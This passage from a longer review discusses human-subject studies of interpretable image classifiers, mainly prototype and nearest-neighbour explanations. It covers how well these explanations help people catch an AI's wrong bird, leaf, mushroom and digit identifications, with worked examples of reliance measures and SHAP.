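*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) introduced ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a tree of yes-or-no questions. At each branch, the network checks whether one prototype appears anywhere in the photo. The result determines which prototype it checks next, until it reaches an endpoint that favours one or more species. Different species can share a prototype, so the tree needs only about 200 prototypes for the 200 bird species, and the network checks about eight of them per photo on average.

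The absence of a feature also counts as evidence. In one example, the tree identifies a scarlet tanager by its red chest, its black wing and the lack of a black stripe near the eye. Each test gives some weight to both the "present" and "absent" branches. If d is the distance between a prototype and the nearest patch, the "present" branch gets e⁻ᵈ and the "absent" branch gets 1 − e⁻ᵈ. Suppose the distances are 0.1 for the chest, 0.2 for the wing and 2.0 for the stripe. The weight of the path to the scarlet tanager is then 0.905 × 0.819 × 0.865, or about 0.64.

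Nauta and colleagues argue that when the tree makes a mistake, people can easily follow its path to find the step that caused it. This would help a developer who already knows the label is wrong, but a user has to notice the bad step without knowing there is one.

### What happened when people judged the predictions

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran the first human experiments on both classifiers. They recruited 950 people online, 50 for each of 19 studies. Some studies tested heatmaps from GradCAM or from BagNet, a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions of a photo.

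Kim and colleagues hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. They also simplified the displays, showing ProtoPNet users the ten prototypes beside the matching regions of the input image, but not the scores or weights. In the agreement task, these users rated how similar each pair looked, then said whether they thought the prediction was right and how confident they were.

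| Explanation, birds | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 46.4% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 37.2% |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 32.8% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 42.4% |

People accepted 53.6% of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions and 62.8% of ProtoTree's. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, saying that people were inclined to believe a prediction when it came with an explanation. Their experiment had no group without explanations, because people shown neither a species name nor an explanation would have had nothing to judge. It therefore can't show how much the prototypes changed people's answers.

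ProtoPNet users accepted right predictions 19.6 percentage points more often than wrong ones, so the prototypes gave them some useful information. The gap was 18.0 points for BagNet, 5.2 for GradCAM and 3.2 for ProtoTree. The ranking is uncertain because the classifiers made different mistakes and scores varied widely between participants. ProtoPNet's correct rejection rate could be ten points higher or lower.

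In the distinction task, people saw explanations for four possible species and had to pick the right one. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. When the AI's first choice was right, people picked it 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, 33.8% with ProtoTree, 71.2% with GradCAM and 45.6% with BagNet.

ProtoTree needed a different version of this task because pilot participants found the full tree overwhelming. The software made all but the last two decisions, and participants then judged whether each of two prototypes was present, which led to one of four species. They scored 33.8%, which means they got each decision right about 58% of the time if the two were equally hard and independent. The tree format doesn't seem to have been the problem, since participants correctly answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree.

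ProtoPNet's 54.5% is less encouraging than it looks, because Kim and colleagues report this task for the two prototype classifiers only on photos that the AI classified correctly. On those photos, the AI's prediction is the true species, so someone who simply picks the most impressive set of matches will often be right. With GradCAM, on photos that the AI got wrong, people picked the true species only 26.4% of the time, but when asked which species the AI had predicted, they were right 53.6% of the time. They could often recognise the AI's prediction without being able to tell that it was wrong. Nobody knows whether ProtoPNet's score would have fallen as far on photos that it misclassified.

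### When the AI's match doesn't look like a match

A "this looks like that" explanation depends on people seeing the resemblance. In HIVE, people's similarity ratings had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's scores (0.06).

For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues report correlations of −0.25 in the distinction task and −0.52 in the agreement task, neither statistically significant. They were looking for a negative correlation, apparently because they compared people's ratings with the model's ranking, in which 1 is the closest match. The p-values they report fit a comparison of only ten ranks, so the test could have missed even moderate agreement between people and the model. These correlations are much weaker evidence of a mismatch than the ProtoTree result.

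Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, measured the mismatch more directly. They criticised HIVE for asking people to rate similarity on a fine scale, which people may interpret differently, and for marking patches with rectangles that could cover more than the region the network had used. Their own participants saw two pairs, each a prototype and its match, with the exact regions outlined, and could say that one pair, both or neither showed similar things.

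Across photos of birds, cars, cats and dogs, and other animals of the cat and dog families, people judged only 40.4% of ProtoPNet's matches and 35.0% of ProtoTree's to be similar. The best of the six prototype methods reached 43.0%. In a separate test of the prototypes themselves, people accepted 65.5% of ProtoPNet's and 89.6% of ProtoTree's as identifying parts of the subject. With ProtoTree in particular, the problem was usually a poor match rather than a poor prototype.

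Like CHM-Corr's irrelevant boxes, poor matches could help users only if they appeared mainly beside wrong labels. But people judged most of ProtoPNet's matches to be poor, even though most of its labels are right.

Davoodi and colleagues also found that people could follow ProtoPNet's reasoning well. When shown the ten strongest prototypes, each with a class number and a relative score, people identified the AI's chosen class 96.0% of the time. The researchers made the task easier by leaving out photos for which ten prototypes weren't enough to reproduce the AI's decision. But people can add up the AI's evidence correctly without knowing whether the bird belongs to the species it chose.

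### What users of a bird app wanted

For *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. Thirteen had at least a few years' birdwatching experience or could identify most local birds, so the group knew far more about birds than the participants in most accept-or-reject experiments.

The researchers showed participants three real identifications by the app: a correct one, a mistake that an experienced birdwatcher might make, and a mistake that no person would make. Each came with four kinds of explanation: a heatmap, similar whole photos, a list of named features with scores, and prototypes with boxes linking them to parts of the input image.

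Fourteen of the 20 participants named prototypes as a favourite. They said birdwatchers think and teach one another by comparing parts, and they liked seeing the parts marked on their own photo. Some found the boxes cluttered or couldn't tell what a prototype was meant to show. One pointed out that feet, which appeared among the prototypes, distinguish very few species.

Kim and colleagues sum up the reaction to whole-photo examples as "intuitive but uninformative". Everyone understood the examples, but many complained that the photos didn't show which features the AI had used. Merlin already displays good photos of each species it suggests, and several participants thought similar training photos added little. Four said the examples would help them decide when to trust the app, because they could make the comparison themselves. Another warned that when species are closely related, examples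 would not help non-experts and could mislead them, as happened in the dog and bird experiments.

### Why a favourite explanation may not catch mistakes

Participants gave their opinions on three identifications instead of accepting or rejecting a series of labels, so the interviews produced no correct rejection rate. Fourteen participants said they would use explanations to get better at identifying birds, and seven said they would use them to decide when to trust the app. Only two mentioned spotting the AI's mistakes as an advantage of prototypes. Counts from open-ended interviews are rough, but these suggest that many participants chose explanations for how well they taught bird identification rather than how well they exposed the AI's mistakes.

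The explanations were also mock-ups. The researchers had no access to Merlin's AI, so they designed examples of what each kind of explanation might look like, and they told participants that the examples weren't real. Participants therefore preferred the idea of comparing parts, and that preference might not hold for a real ProtoPNet if people judged well under half of its matches to be similar.

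HIVE found that participants' preference for explanations did not match how well they performed with them. Across all the methods, participants said that a model without explanations would have to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would switch to it for a low-risk task such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk tasks. Yet on every method tested with birds, they had rejected fewer than half of the wrong predictions. Their ratings of how well they understood the method fell slightly after they learned their scores, and several said they had expected to do better.

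Some Merlin users foresaw the problem. One said that a convincing explanation of a wrong identification would be "detrimental" to people trying to learn, because they would remember the wrong bird. None of this shows that experienced birdwatchers would be fooled as often as HIVE's participants. Someone who knows that a marsh wren has a white eyebrow could notice that no prototype covers it, but neither study tested this.

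### Newer tests of prototypes

Much of the recent research still asks people about the explanations rather than the AI's answers. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) used a study with people to check whether the parts its model had learned were consistent across photos. *Tell me why* (2025) includes a similar check and acknowledges that judging the effect on clinical work would require a more complex study like HIVE. Consistency matters because people can't compare a beak with a prototype that sometimes represents a beak and sometimes a branch, but even a consistent beak prototype can support the wrong species.

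The user study in *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) also consists mostly of ratings and preferences. ProDG uses an image generator to create prototypes for a classifier that is already trained, so it can work when the training photos are confidential. Participants rated the generated pictures from 1 to 5 on how closely they resembled the input image, whether their features were visible in it, and how well they fitted together. They also ranked three methods by how well each reflected the AI's decision. ProDG had the best average rank (1.85), just ahead of the earlier method InfoDisent (1.95).

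In the one question with a right answer, participants chose which of two explanations suited the input image. One was built from the classes that the AI found most likely and the other from random classes. Participants were right 73% of the time on ImageNet photos and less often on birds. The paper compares this with 57% for EPIC, the group's earlier method, but that figure matches the result of EPIC's harder test, which used the AI's two most likely classes. People did not judge whether the AI was right in either test.

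In another part of the *EPIC* study, Borycki and colleagues repeated HIVE's agreement task with 60 people for each set of photos. EPIC looks for separate visual features inside a trained network, picks the ones that contributed most to the predicted class, and shows the training photos in which each is strongest. On ImageNet, people accepted 63.7% of the correct predictions and rejected 44.7% of the wrong ones.

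People accepted wrong bird predictions more often than right ones (70.6% versus 61.1%). Each person answered 20 questions, and if about half of the 1,200 answers concerned wrong predictions, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. As in HIVE, there was no comparison group without explanations. Participants in HIVE had judged both right and wrong ProtoPNet predictions more accurately, though the photos and participants were different.

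In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of adding prototype explanations to an AI's estimates. Ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. They judged 65 images each time, first without AI, then with the AI's estimates, and finally with both the estimates and prototype explanations.

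| What clinicians had | Average error |
|---|---|
| No AI | 23.5 days |
| AI's estimate | 15.7 days |
| AI's estimate and prototypes | 14.3 days |

The AI's estimates produced a large improvement. Prototypes added a further gain of 1.4 days, which was not statistically significant. The AI alone had an average error of only 9.4 days. Nicolson and colleagues also measured how often clinicians followed the AI when it was more accurate than they were and ignored it when it was less accurate. This share rose from 65.8% to 69.2% with prototypes, also not a significant change. The study had ten participants, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The clinicians did become slightly but significantly more confident in their own estimates.

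Some clinicians became more accurate with the prototypes and others less. Those who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to have improved (a correlation of −0.74 between their ratings and the change in their error). So people's opinions of an explanation can sometimes be a good guide to its value. However, these clinicians had just used the explanations on 65 images, whereas the Merlin users were reacting to mock-ups. Nothing the researchers recorded before the final stage, including age, experience and attitudes to AI, predicted who would benefit.

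## Bird identification measured before and after AI advice

The clinicians who estimated fetal age first worked without AI, so the researchers could see how its advice changed each person's judgement. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) used a similar design with birds. Its 274 participants named the bird in a photo, saw an AI's suggestion, and could then change their answer. When the AI was wrong, participants who also saw similar training photos were more likely to give up a right answer than those who saw only the suggestion. They also seemed somewhat more willing to correct a wrong answer when the AI was right. The two effects roughly cancelled, so final accuracy hardly differed between the groups.

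### Why a first answer is needed

In an accept-or-reject task, the final decision doesn't show how the participant would have identified the bird without the AI. Someone who accepts a correct label may have learned it from the AI or recognised the bird anyway, and someone who accepts a wrong label may have abandoned a correct answer or had no better idea.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that researchers can separate these cases only if people answer once before seeing the advice. They see an ethical difference as well: it matters whether the AI led someone into a mistake or the person would have made it alone. They leave out cases where the person and the AI are both right or both wrong at first, and define two measures for the rest:

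relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one ÷ all cases where the first answer was wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases where the first answer was right and the AI was wrong

AI reliance and self-reliance both run from 0 to 100%, and higher is better. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and someone who never changes an answer scores the reverse.

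Here is an invented participant who sees twelve birds, with an AI that is right on seven of them:

| AI's suggestion | First answer | Number of birds | What the participant does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 3 | Keeps all three answers |
| Right | Wrong | 4 | Switches to the AI's answer on two |
| Wrong | Right | 4 | Keeps the right answer on three, switches on one |
| Wrong | Wrong, same species as the AI's | 1 | Keeps the answer |

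The participant's relative AI reliance is 2 ÷ 4 = 50%, and their relative self-reliance is 3 ÷ 4 = 75%. They started with seven right answers and finished with eight. Their final answers matched five of the AI's seven right suggestions and two of its five wrong ones. They had switched to the AI's answer in only two of those five right matches and one of the two wrong ones, which the researchers could not have seen from the final answers alone.

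Self-reliance is narrower than the correct rejection rate because it covers only people who already had the right answer. A self-reliance of 75% doesn't mean that people rejected 75% of the AI's mistakes, so these figures can't be compared directly with the accept-or-reject results.

Studies now usually record a person's answer before showing the AI's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI at the right times, and 20 of them did this. About ten used the two measures above.

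But giving a first answer can change what people do. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), radiologists who recorded a provisional decision before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, and found the advice less useful. People who have already named a species may likewise stick to it, so an app that shows its answer immediately could have more influence than this design suggests.

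### Twelve birds, four kinds of advice

Casolin and colleagues used photos from CUB-200 and gave participants one reference photo of each species, because they didn't expect participants to know birds. Everyone saw the same twelve photos in random order. The AI was right on seven (58%), a rate the researchers chose to match people's accuracy in pilot studies. They told participants only that its accuracy was similar to that of an "average person completing this task". Always following the AI would therefore hardly have improved the average participant's accuracy, whereas most of the classifiers in the earlier bird experiments are right more than 80% of the time in ordinary use.

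The researchers assigned each person at random to one of four conditions:

- The AI's suggestion with no explanation.
- The suggestion with SHAP highlighting, which marks the pixels that contributed most to the AI's answer.
- The suggestion with the two nearest neighbours in the training set.
- The suggestion with the same two neighbours, this time with SHAP highlighting.

SHAP uses a rule from game theory that divides a payoff among players according to what each one adds. Suppose a classifier gives a species a score of 10% with the head and wing hidden, 50% with only the head visible, 20% with only the wing visible, and 70% with both visible. Revealing the head adds 40 points if it is revealed first and 50 if it is revealed after the wing, so its contribution is the average, 45. The wing adds 10 or 20, for an average of 15. The two contributions add up to the full rise of 60 points. A photo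 has too many pixels for the software to try every order, so it estimates the contributions from the network's internal calculations.

The neighbours came from ExMatchina, a method that compares images by cosine similarity at the last convolutional layer. It searched the whole training set, so it could return a species other than the one the AI suggested. But for ten of the twelve birds, including four of the five that the AI got wrong, both neighbours belonged to the suggested species. Participants therefore seldom saw the kind of contrast that *PCNN* provides with photos from five species. The photos also had no species names, so for the other two birds participants had to notice unaided that one photo showed a different species.

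### More mistakes corrected, more right answers lost

| What people saw with the suggestion | First answers right | Final answers right | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| SHAP highlighting | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Two neighbours | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Both | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

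All four groups kept most of their correct answers when the AI disagreed with them. People without explanations gave up about one in nine of those answers after wrong advice, compared with about one in five for people shown the neighbours and more than one in four for people shown both. Plain neighbours had the same persuasive effect in the accept-or-reject bird experiment, but here they persuaded people who had already identified the bird correctly.

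Participants shown neighbours relied more on the AI, but overall accuracy doesn't show the harm because their extra corrections offset the extra right answers they lost. The AI gave seven right suggestions and five wrong ones, and first answers were right about 59% of the time. A typical participant therefore had about three chances to correct a mistake and three to lose a right answer. At the measured rates, someone without an explanation would correct 1.2 mistakes and lose 0.3 right answers, a net gain of about 0.9 birds out of twelve. Someone with neighbours would correct 1.5 and lose 0.6, also a net gain of about 0.9. With both kinds of explanation, the gain would be 0.7. These estimates are close to the measured rises in accuracy of 7.2, 7.3 and 5.5 percentage points, respectively.

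If the AI had been more accurate, getting ten of the twelve birds right, and people had behaved the same way, those shown nearest-neighbour examples would have correctly identified about 1.7 more birds after the advice, compared with 1.5 more for those given no explanations. This small advantage depends on the difference in how much the two groups relied on the AI (49.0% with examples, 41.1% without), which could easily be due to chance.

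People became slightly more confident in their answers after seeing the AI's suggestion. The rise was about 0.2 on a five-point scale in every group, with or without an explanation.

### What was statistically significant

Casolin and colleagues found significant differences among the four groups on both measures, but most of their follow-up comparisons pooled the two groups that saw neighbours. Self-reliance was about 13 points lower in these pooled groups than among people who saw no explanation, with a plausible range of 1 to 25 points. It was also significantly lower than in the no-explanation and SHAP highlighting groups combined, but not significantly lower than in the SHAP group alone.

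The fall for plain neighbours is less certain than the pooled result suggests. Applying the researchers' method to their published averages gives a drop of 9.5 points, but the true effect could be anything from a rise of 4 points to a fall of 23. For neighbours with highlighting, the drop is 16.1 points, with a range of about 2 to 30. The evidence that examples made people give up right answers is therefore stronger for neighbours with highlighting. Casolin and colleagues suggest that adding highlighting to the neighbours may have overloaded people with information, but the difference between the two displays could be due to chance.

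The pooled neighbour groups scored significantly higher on AI reliance than people who saw SHAP highlighting, by about 17 points. They also scored higher than the two groups without neighbours combined, but their lead of about nine points over people with no explanation was not significant. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that examples made people less likely to resist wrong advice than that they helped people accept right advice. It also gives no sign that SHAP highlighting was useful. In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, where 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised AI reliance from 29.59% to 38.87% and barely changed self-reliance.

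The pooling is a reasonable way to test whether examples matter in any form. Scheffé's method, which the researchers used, accounts for comparisons chosen after seeing the data but not for the number of outcomes and subgroups they examined. They describe the whole analysis as exploratory, and they accepted a looser standard of evidence for some subgroup results, including the finding that displays differed only among people whose first answers were at least as accurate as the AI's. That may be because these people had more right answers to lose, and a high score on twelve photos with reference pictures doesn't establish birding expertise.

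Splitting participants by their initial accuracy also weakens the case for complementary performance. In all four groups, average final accuracy was significantly higher than both the group's initial accuracy and the AI's 58%. But participants who started below the AI's accuracy improved without significantly surpassing it, and those who started at or above it finished ahead of the AI largely because they were already accurate. Among the stronger participants, only those without an explanation improved significantly, and that result was weak.

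### Five wrong suggestions

The small number of birds is a more serious problem than the number of participants. Everyone judged the same five wrong suggestions, so one especially convincing pair of neighbours could account for much of the fall in self-reliance. The published ranges show only how much the results might vary with different participants, not with different birds.

Using few birds also makes each person's score coarse. With three chances to keep a right answer, a participant can score only 0, 33, 67 or 100%. Schemmer and colleagues avoid this by adding up everyone's cases before dividing, but then people who make more mistakes at first count for more in the AI reliance figure. Casolin and colleagues instead calculated a score for each person and averaged the scores. When a person had no relevant cases (zero divided by zero), they entered 50%. For example, someone who correctly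 names all seven birds that the AI also gets right has no mistakes for the AI to correct. A group with more such people would have an average AI reliance closer to 50%, whatever its members did with the advice.

Of the participants, 95 came from an online crowdsourcing site, 46 were recruited in person at a university, and 133 were psychology undergraduates fulfilling a course requirement. The online workers earned a bonus of five cents for each correct final answer, while the others received a coffee voucher or course credit. Random assignment should have spread these differences across the four groups, but people with no reward for accuracy may have looked less closely at the neighbours than someone who wants to identify a bird they have seen.

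### Guessing the AI's answer

In the second part of the experiment, Casolin and colleagues measured how well the same people understood the AI. Participants saw four new photos with the explanations but without the AI's suggestion, and had to guess what the suggestion would be. Those who had worked without explanations provided a baseline.

When the AI was wrong and both neighbours came from the species it suggested, people who saw neighbours guessed the AI's answer 34 percentage points more often (plausibly 13 to 55) than people who saw only highlighting. When the AI was right but one neighbour belonged to another species, people who saw neighbours did 29 points worse (plausibly 5 to 53). Each difference comes from a single photo, because there were only four photos, one for each combination of right or wrong suggestion and matching or mixed neighbours.

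Participants could recognise the AI's wrong answers and still follow them because the two tasks require different knowledge. To guess the AI's answer, a participant only has to recognise the species in the neighbours. If the AI has mistaken one sparrow for another, the neighbours are two photos of the second sparrow. In the first part, participants already had the AI's answer on the screen and needed to know whether the bird in the input image belonged to that species. Two very similar photos of the species made it look as though it did, and a closer match makes a wrong answer harder to reject even though it also makes the mistake easier to predict.

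Casolin and colleagues acknowledge that people may have worked out what the AI was predicting without learning why. They adapted the task from *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021). Colin and colleagues had tried to prevent this problem by showing participants explanations only while they learned how the classifier behaved, then having them predict its answers to new photos without explanations. They point out that if an explanation stays on the screen and gives away the prediction, people can score perfectly without learning anything about the classifier.

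Their version can show that people have learned a general rule. One of their classifiers distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. By the third session, people who had trained with GradCAM heatmaps correctly predicted its answers 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those who had trained without explanations. Someone who knows that a classifier relies on snow has a reason to doubt its answer on a snowy photo. Casolin and colleagues' participants could guess the AI's answer from two photos without knowing such a rule.

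### When examples did expose mistakes

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) had already compared predicting an AI's answer with making a decision. Participants saw photos of meals, and the question was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time explained its answers with either four photos of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had detected.

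In the prediction task, 183 people guessed the AI's answer from explanations that used either photos or ingredient lists, and were right 64% of the time with either kind. In the decision task, 65 people saw the AI's recommendation with both kinds of explanation, one in each half of the session. When the AI was wrong, they made the right decision 63% of the time with photos and 48% with ingredient lists, a significant difference. When the AI was right, they did about equally well with both. The results of the prediction task did not indicate that photos would help people resist the AI's mistakes.

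People making decisions preferred the ingredient lists and trusted them more, although they caught fewer mistakes with them. People predicting the AI's answers preferred the photos. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that predicting the AI's answers forces people to study the explanations, while someone making a decision can save effort by accepting the recommendation.

The photos probably worked better in the food experiment than in the bird experiment because participants knew what the food was. In one trial, the AI labelled churros with chocolate as sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the photos of fries made the mistake easy to see. Someone who has only one reference photo of each bird species is much less likely to notice a mistake from two photos of the wrong sparrow. The food result compares photos with ingredient lists, so it doesn't show that photos helped people catch more of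 the AI's mistakes than a recommendation with no explanation would have.

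## Leaves, mushrooms and unfamiliar handwriting

Similar photos helped people spot the AI's mistakes about food, probably because people know what foods such as churros look like. Researchers have also tested nearest-neighbour examples with leaves, mushrooms and handwritten digits, including digits in a script the participants couldn't read. The examples improved people's decisions about leaves and mushrooms. With familiar digits, the examples made the AI's errors seem less wrong. People accepted more than half of the AI's errors on the unfamiliar script, despite having examples to compare.

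### Leaves from ten species

*How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users’ Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with 33 staff at a US research laboratory. About half of them analysed data at work or had a background in machine learning. In each trial, participants saw a leaf and a classifier's suggestion, such as "hazel", and decided whether to follow it.

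The researchers used 125 leaves from ten species. Their classifier used 14 measurements of each leaf, such as how elongated it was, and identified 71% of leaves correctly. To find examples, the software linked every leaf to its nearest neighbours in the classifier's internal representation. It then traced the shortest paths outward from the input leaf, through leaves of the predicted species, and stopped each path at the first leaf of another species. It dropped any path that never reached another species. Participants therefore saw leaves from both the predicted species and others, as in the five-species bird display.

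The examples came in three layouts. A grid gave each species its own column, with the closest leaves at the top. A tree showed the paths from the input leaf to the rival species. A graph added more links between similar leaves and usually had the input near the centre. Each leaf appeared as a greyscale photo or a rose chart, a circular chart of its 14 measurements.

Every participant worked with all three layouts and without examples, using photos on one day and charts on another. Each of these eight conditions had 27 main trials, and the suggestion was right in 20 of them. The researchers told participants to expect the suggestions to be right about 70–90% of the time. After each decision, participants learned whether the suggestion had been right.

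### Better decisions about leaves

Yang and colleagues measured "appropriate trust", the share of decisions in which someone followed a right suggestion or rejected a wrong one, which is the same as overall accuracy. Overtrust is the share of all decisions in which someone followed a wrong suggestion, and undertrust is the share in which someone rejected a right one. Seven of the 27 suggestions were wrong, so a person who followed every suggestion would have an overtrust score of just 26%.

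The researchers report each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect. Examples raised appropriate trust by 0.84 (plausibly 0.58 to 1.11) and lowered overtrust by 1.01 (plausibly 0.42 to 1.66). Photo examples also lowered undertrust, by 0.41. So people rejected more wrong suggestions and accepted more right ones, which nearest-neighbour examples had not achieved with dogs or birds.

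Rose charts reduced overtrust too, but their effect on undertrust was unclear. Overall, people made much better decisions with photos than with charts, a difference of 1.90 in appropriate trust. The layout made little difference to decisions with photos, although participants found the grid the most helpful.

One reason for the better result may be that participants had less information to use when they weren't shown neighbours. In the dog and bird experiments by Nguyen and colleagues in 2021 and 2022, people without neighbours could still see several photos of the predicted class. In the leaf experiment, participants saw one leaf of each species during training and, without examples, later relied largely on memory. Part of the benefit may therefore come simply from seeing what a hazel leaf looks like, which random hazel leaves could also have shown.

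Feedback may also have helped. Each person completed 216 main trials with only 125 leaves, so they must have judged some leaves more than once, as photos or as charts. They could learn the species as they went, and the examples gave them more leaves to learn from. Someone using an identification app rarely finds out whether its answer was right.

Yang and colleagues conclude that people and the classifier, helped by examples, made much better decisions together than either would alone. The classifier's suggestion was correct in 74% of the main trials, which is a fair baseline for the classifier alone. But every condition included that suggestion, so the experiment didn't measure how well people could identify leaves by themselves.

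### Edible or poisonous

Accepting a wrong label for a mushroom can be fatal. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of explanation in a mushroom-picking task with 501 participants. One group saw GradCAM heatmaps, another saw nearest neighbours, and a third saw concepts from network dissection, a method that finds parts of a network that respond to things people can name, such as a colour or texture.

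Nearest neighbours improved decisions the most, but the effects varied between mushrooms. Every kind of explanation seemed particularly effective when it gave people a reason to doubt a wrong classification or trust a right one.

Casolin and colleagues describe the result more narrowly, writing that the heatmaps had no significant effect and that examples helped only when the AI's advice was wrong. Humer and colleagues do not limit the benefit to wrong advice in their abstract. Both accounts can be true, because catching more wrong advice would by itself raise overall accuracy. Examples could also have helped people trust the AI on particular mushrooms without making a significant difference across all the cases where its advice was right.

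If Casolin and colleagues are right, the result is the reverse of the one for dogs, where neighbours led people to accept more right labels but also more wrong ones. It would also be the pattern a mushroom picker needs, because missing a meal by leaving an edible mushroom is much less serious than risking death by picking a poisonous one.

Deciding whether to pick a mushroom is also different from checking its species. In an earlier experiment, *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, 410 people on a virtual mushroom hunt had to pick the edible mushrooms and leave the poisonous ones. If the AI mistakes one edible species for another, a picker who accepts the wrong name can still make the right decision. The dangerous mistakes are between an edible species and a poisonous lookalike, and neighbours are also most likely to hide these mistakes.

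In that earlier experiment, people who saw explanations made better decisions than people who saw only the AI's classification. The explanations combined heatmaps with examples, so the improvement could have come from either. The later experiment tested them separately, and its results favour the examples.

### Misread digits

In *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of examples when people can usually see the right answer for themselves. Their three experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. They compared people's judgements with and without nearest neighbours, and varied the network's error rate from 3% to 60%.

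Their method finds neighbours that gave the network similar evidence for its answer. In its last layer, a network scores each class by multiplying every number in the image's vector by a learned weight for that class, then adding up the results. The method compares these products instead of the original numbers. In the invented example below, the network has classified an image as a "7", and its weights for that class are 1.5, −0.5 and 0.

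| Image | Vector | Products | Distance between vectors | Distance between products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (2, 1, 3) | (3, −0.5, 0) | – | – |
| Training image A | (3, 1, 3) | (4.5, −0.5, 0) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Training image B | (2, 1, 0) | (3, −0.5, 0) | 3 | 0 |

An ordinary L2 search would choose image A, but the new method chooses image B because the third number has no effect on the score for "7". This makes the neighbours a better guide to why the network answered "7". But if the third number measured a loop that showed the digit was a 9, the method would still ignore it when choosing examples.

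Kenny and colleagues found that examples changed people's opinions of only the network's errors, which seemed "less incorrect". *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020), an earlier paper on the group's digit experiments, reports the same effect in two experiments with 349 participants in total.

Ford and Keane (2022) report in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* that people still recognised the errors as errors. The examples had no similar effect on judgements of correct labels, so they didn't simply make people more agreeable.

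People may have been judging how understandable the mistake was. If the network classifies a 7 with a very short top stroke as a 1, three training images of 1s with a similar stroke make the error look reasonable. A participant might then consider the label less wrong without believing that the digit is a 1. In an accept-or-reject task, that participant would still reject the label.

The examples also did not increase trust in the network. Trust fell once the network got more than about 3 or 4% of cases wrong.

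### A script the participants couldn't read

Ford and Keane repeated the task with digits from Kannada, a language of southern India with its own script. They recruited 96 native English speakers from the US, the UK and Ireland. Each person judged 21 labels for familiar digits and 21 for Kannada digits, with 9 wrong labels in each set. Every label came with three nearest neighbours. Before each set, participants saw each digit's name and an average image of it.

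Participants rated the correctness of each label from 1 to 5. The researchers counted 4 or 5 as accepting the label and 1 or 2 as rejecting it.

| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of right labels | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Average rating of wrong labels | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Right labels accepted | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 77% | 43% |
| Time spent on each right label | 11.5 seconds | 13.3 seconds |
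| Time spent on each wrong label | 15.4 seconds | 15.4 seconds |

The percentages appear to leave out neutral ratings of 3. For right labels, the published totals are 1,144 judgements of familiar digits and 1,097 of Kannada digits, out of a possible 1,152 each. If the researchers also left out neutral ratings for wrong labels, 57% of the remaining judgements of Kannada errors accepted the wrong label. This is consistent with the average rating of 3.15, which is slightly above neutral.

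Ford and Keane attribute the difference to what readers know about acceptable variation. A reader of familiar digits knows that a handwritten 2 may have a loop at the bottom, and that a closed loop at the top would make it an 8. Someone new to Kannada can see that two characters differ but doesn't know whether the difference changes the number. Three similar examples don't settle this, because they show only a small part of the variation within one class.

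Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation, because people spent the same time on wrong labels in both scripts. They also rated the examples about as helpful for Kannada errors (3.71 out of 5) as for errors in the familiar script (3.49), despite missing many more of the Kannada errors. So asking an app's users whether the examples were helpful would not reveal that they were missing most of its mistakes.

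Ford and Keane say that the examples did not improve people's ability to spot Kannada errors. Their experiment can't establish this because everyone saw examples, and people without them might have rejected more or fewer than 43% of the errors. The Kannada errors may also have been harder to see. The researchers matched the two sets by how closely each image resembled the average for its class, but this doesn't guarantee that wrong digits were equally easy to confuse with the right ones in both sets. Testing people who read Kannada would show how much of the gap came from the images.

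### Choosing more typical examples

The same two researchers tested a remedy in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*. Their software looks for examples with the usual features of the predicted class, even if they are less similar to the input image. It does this in six steps:

1. For each training image, it makes 500 altered copies and uses the network's answers to estimate which regions mattered most. This technique is called LIME.
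2. It combines the results from 1,000 images of each class and keeps the regions that recur.
3. It blanks out each of these regions in images from the class and measures how much the network's confidence changes, then discards regions that make little difference.
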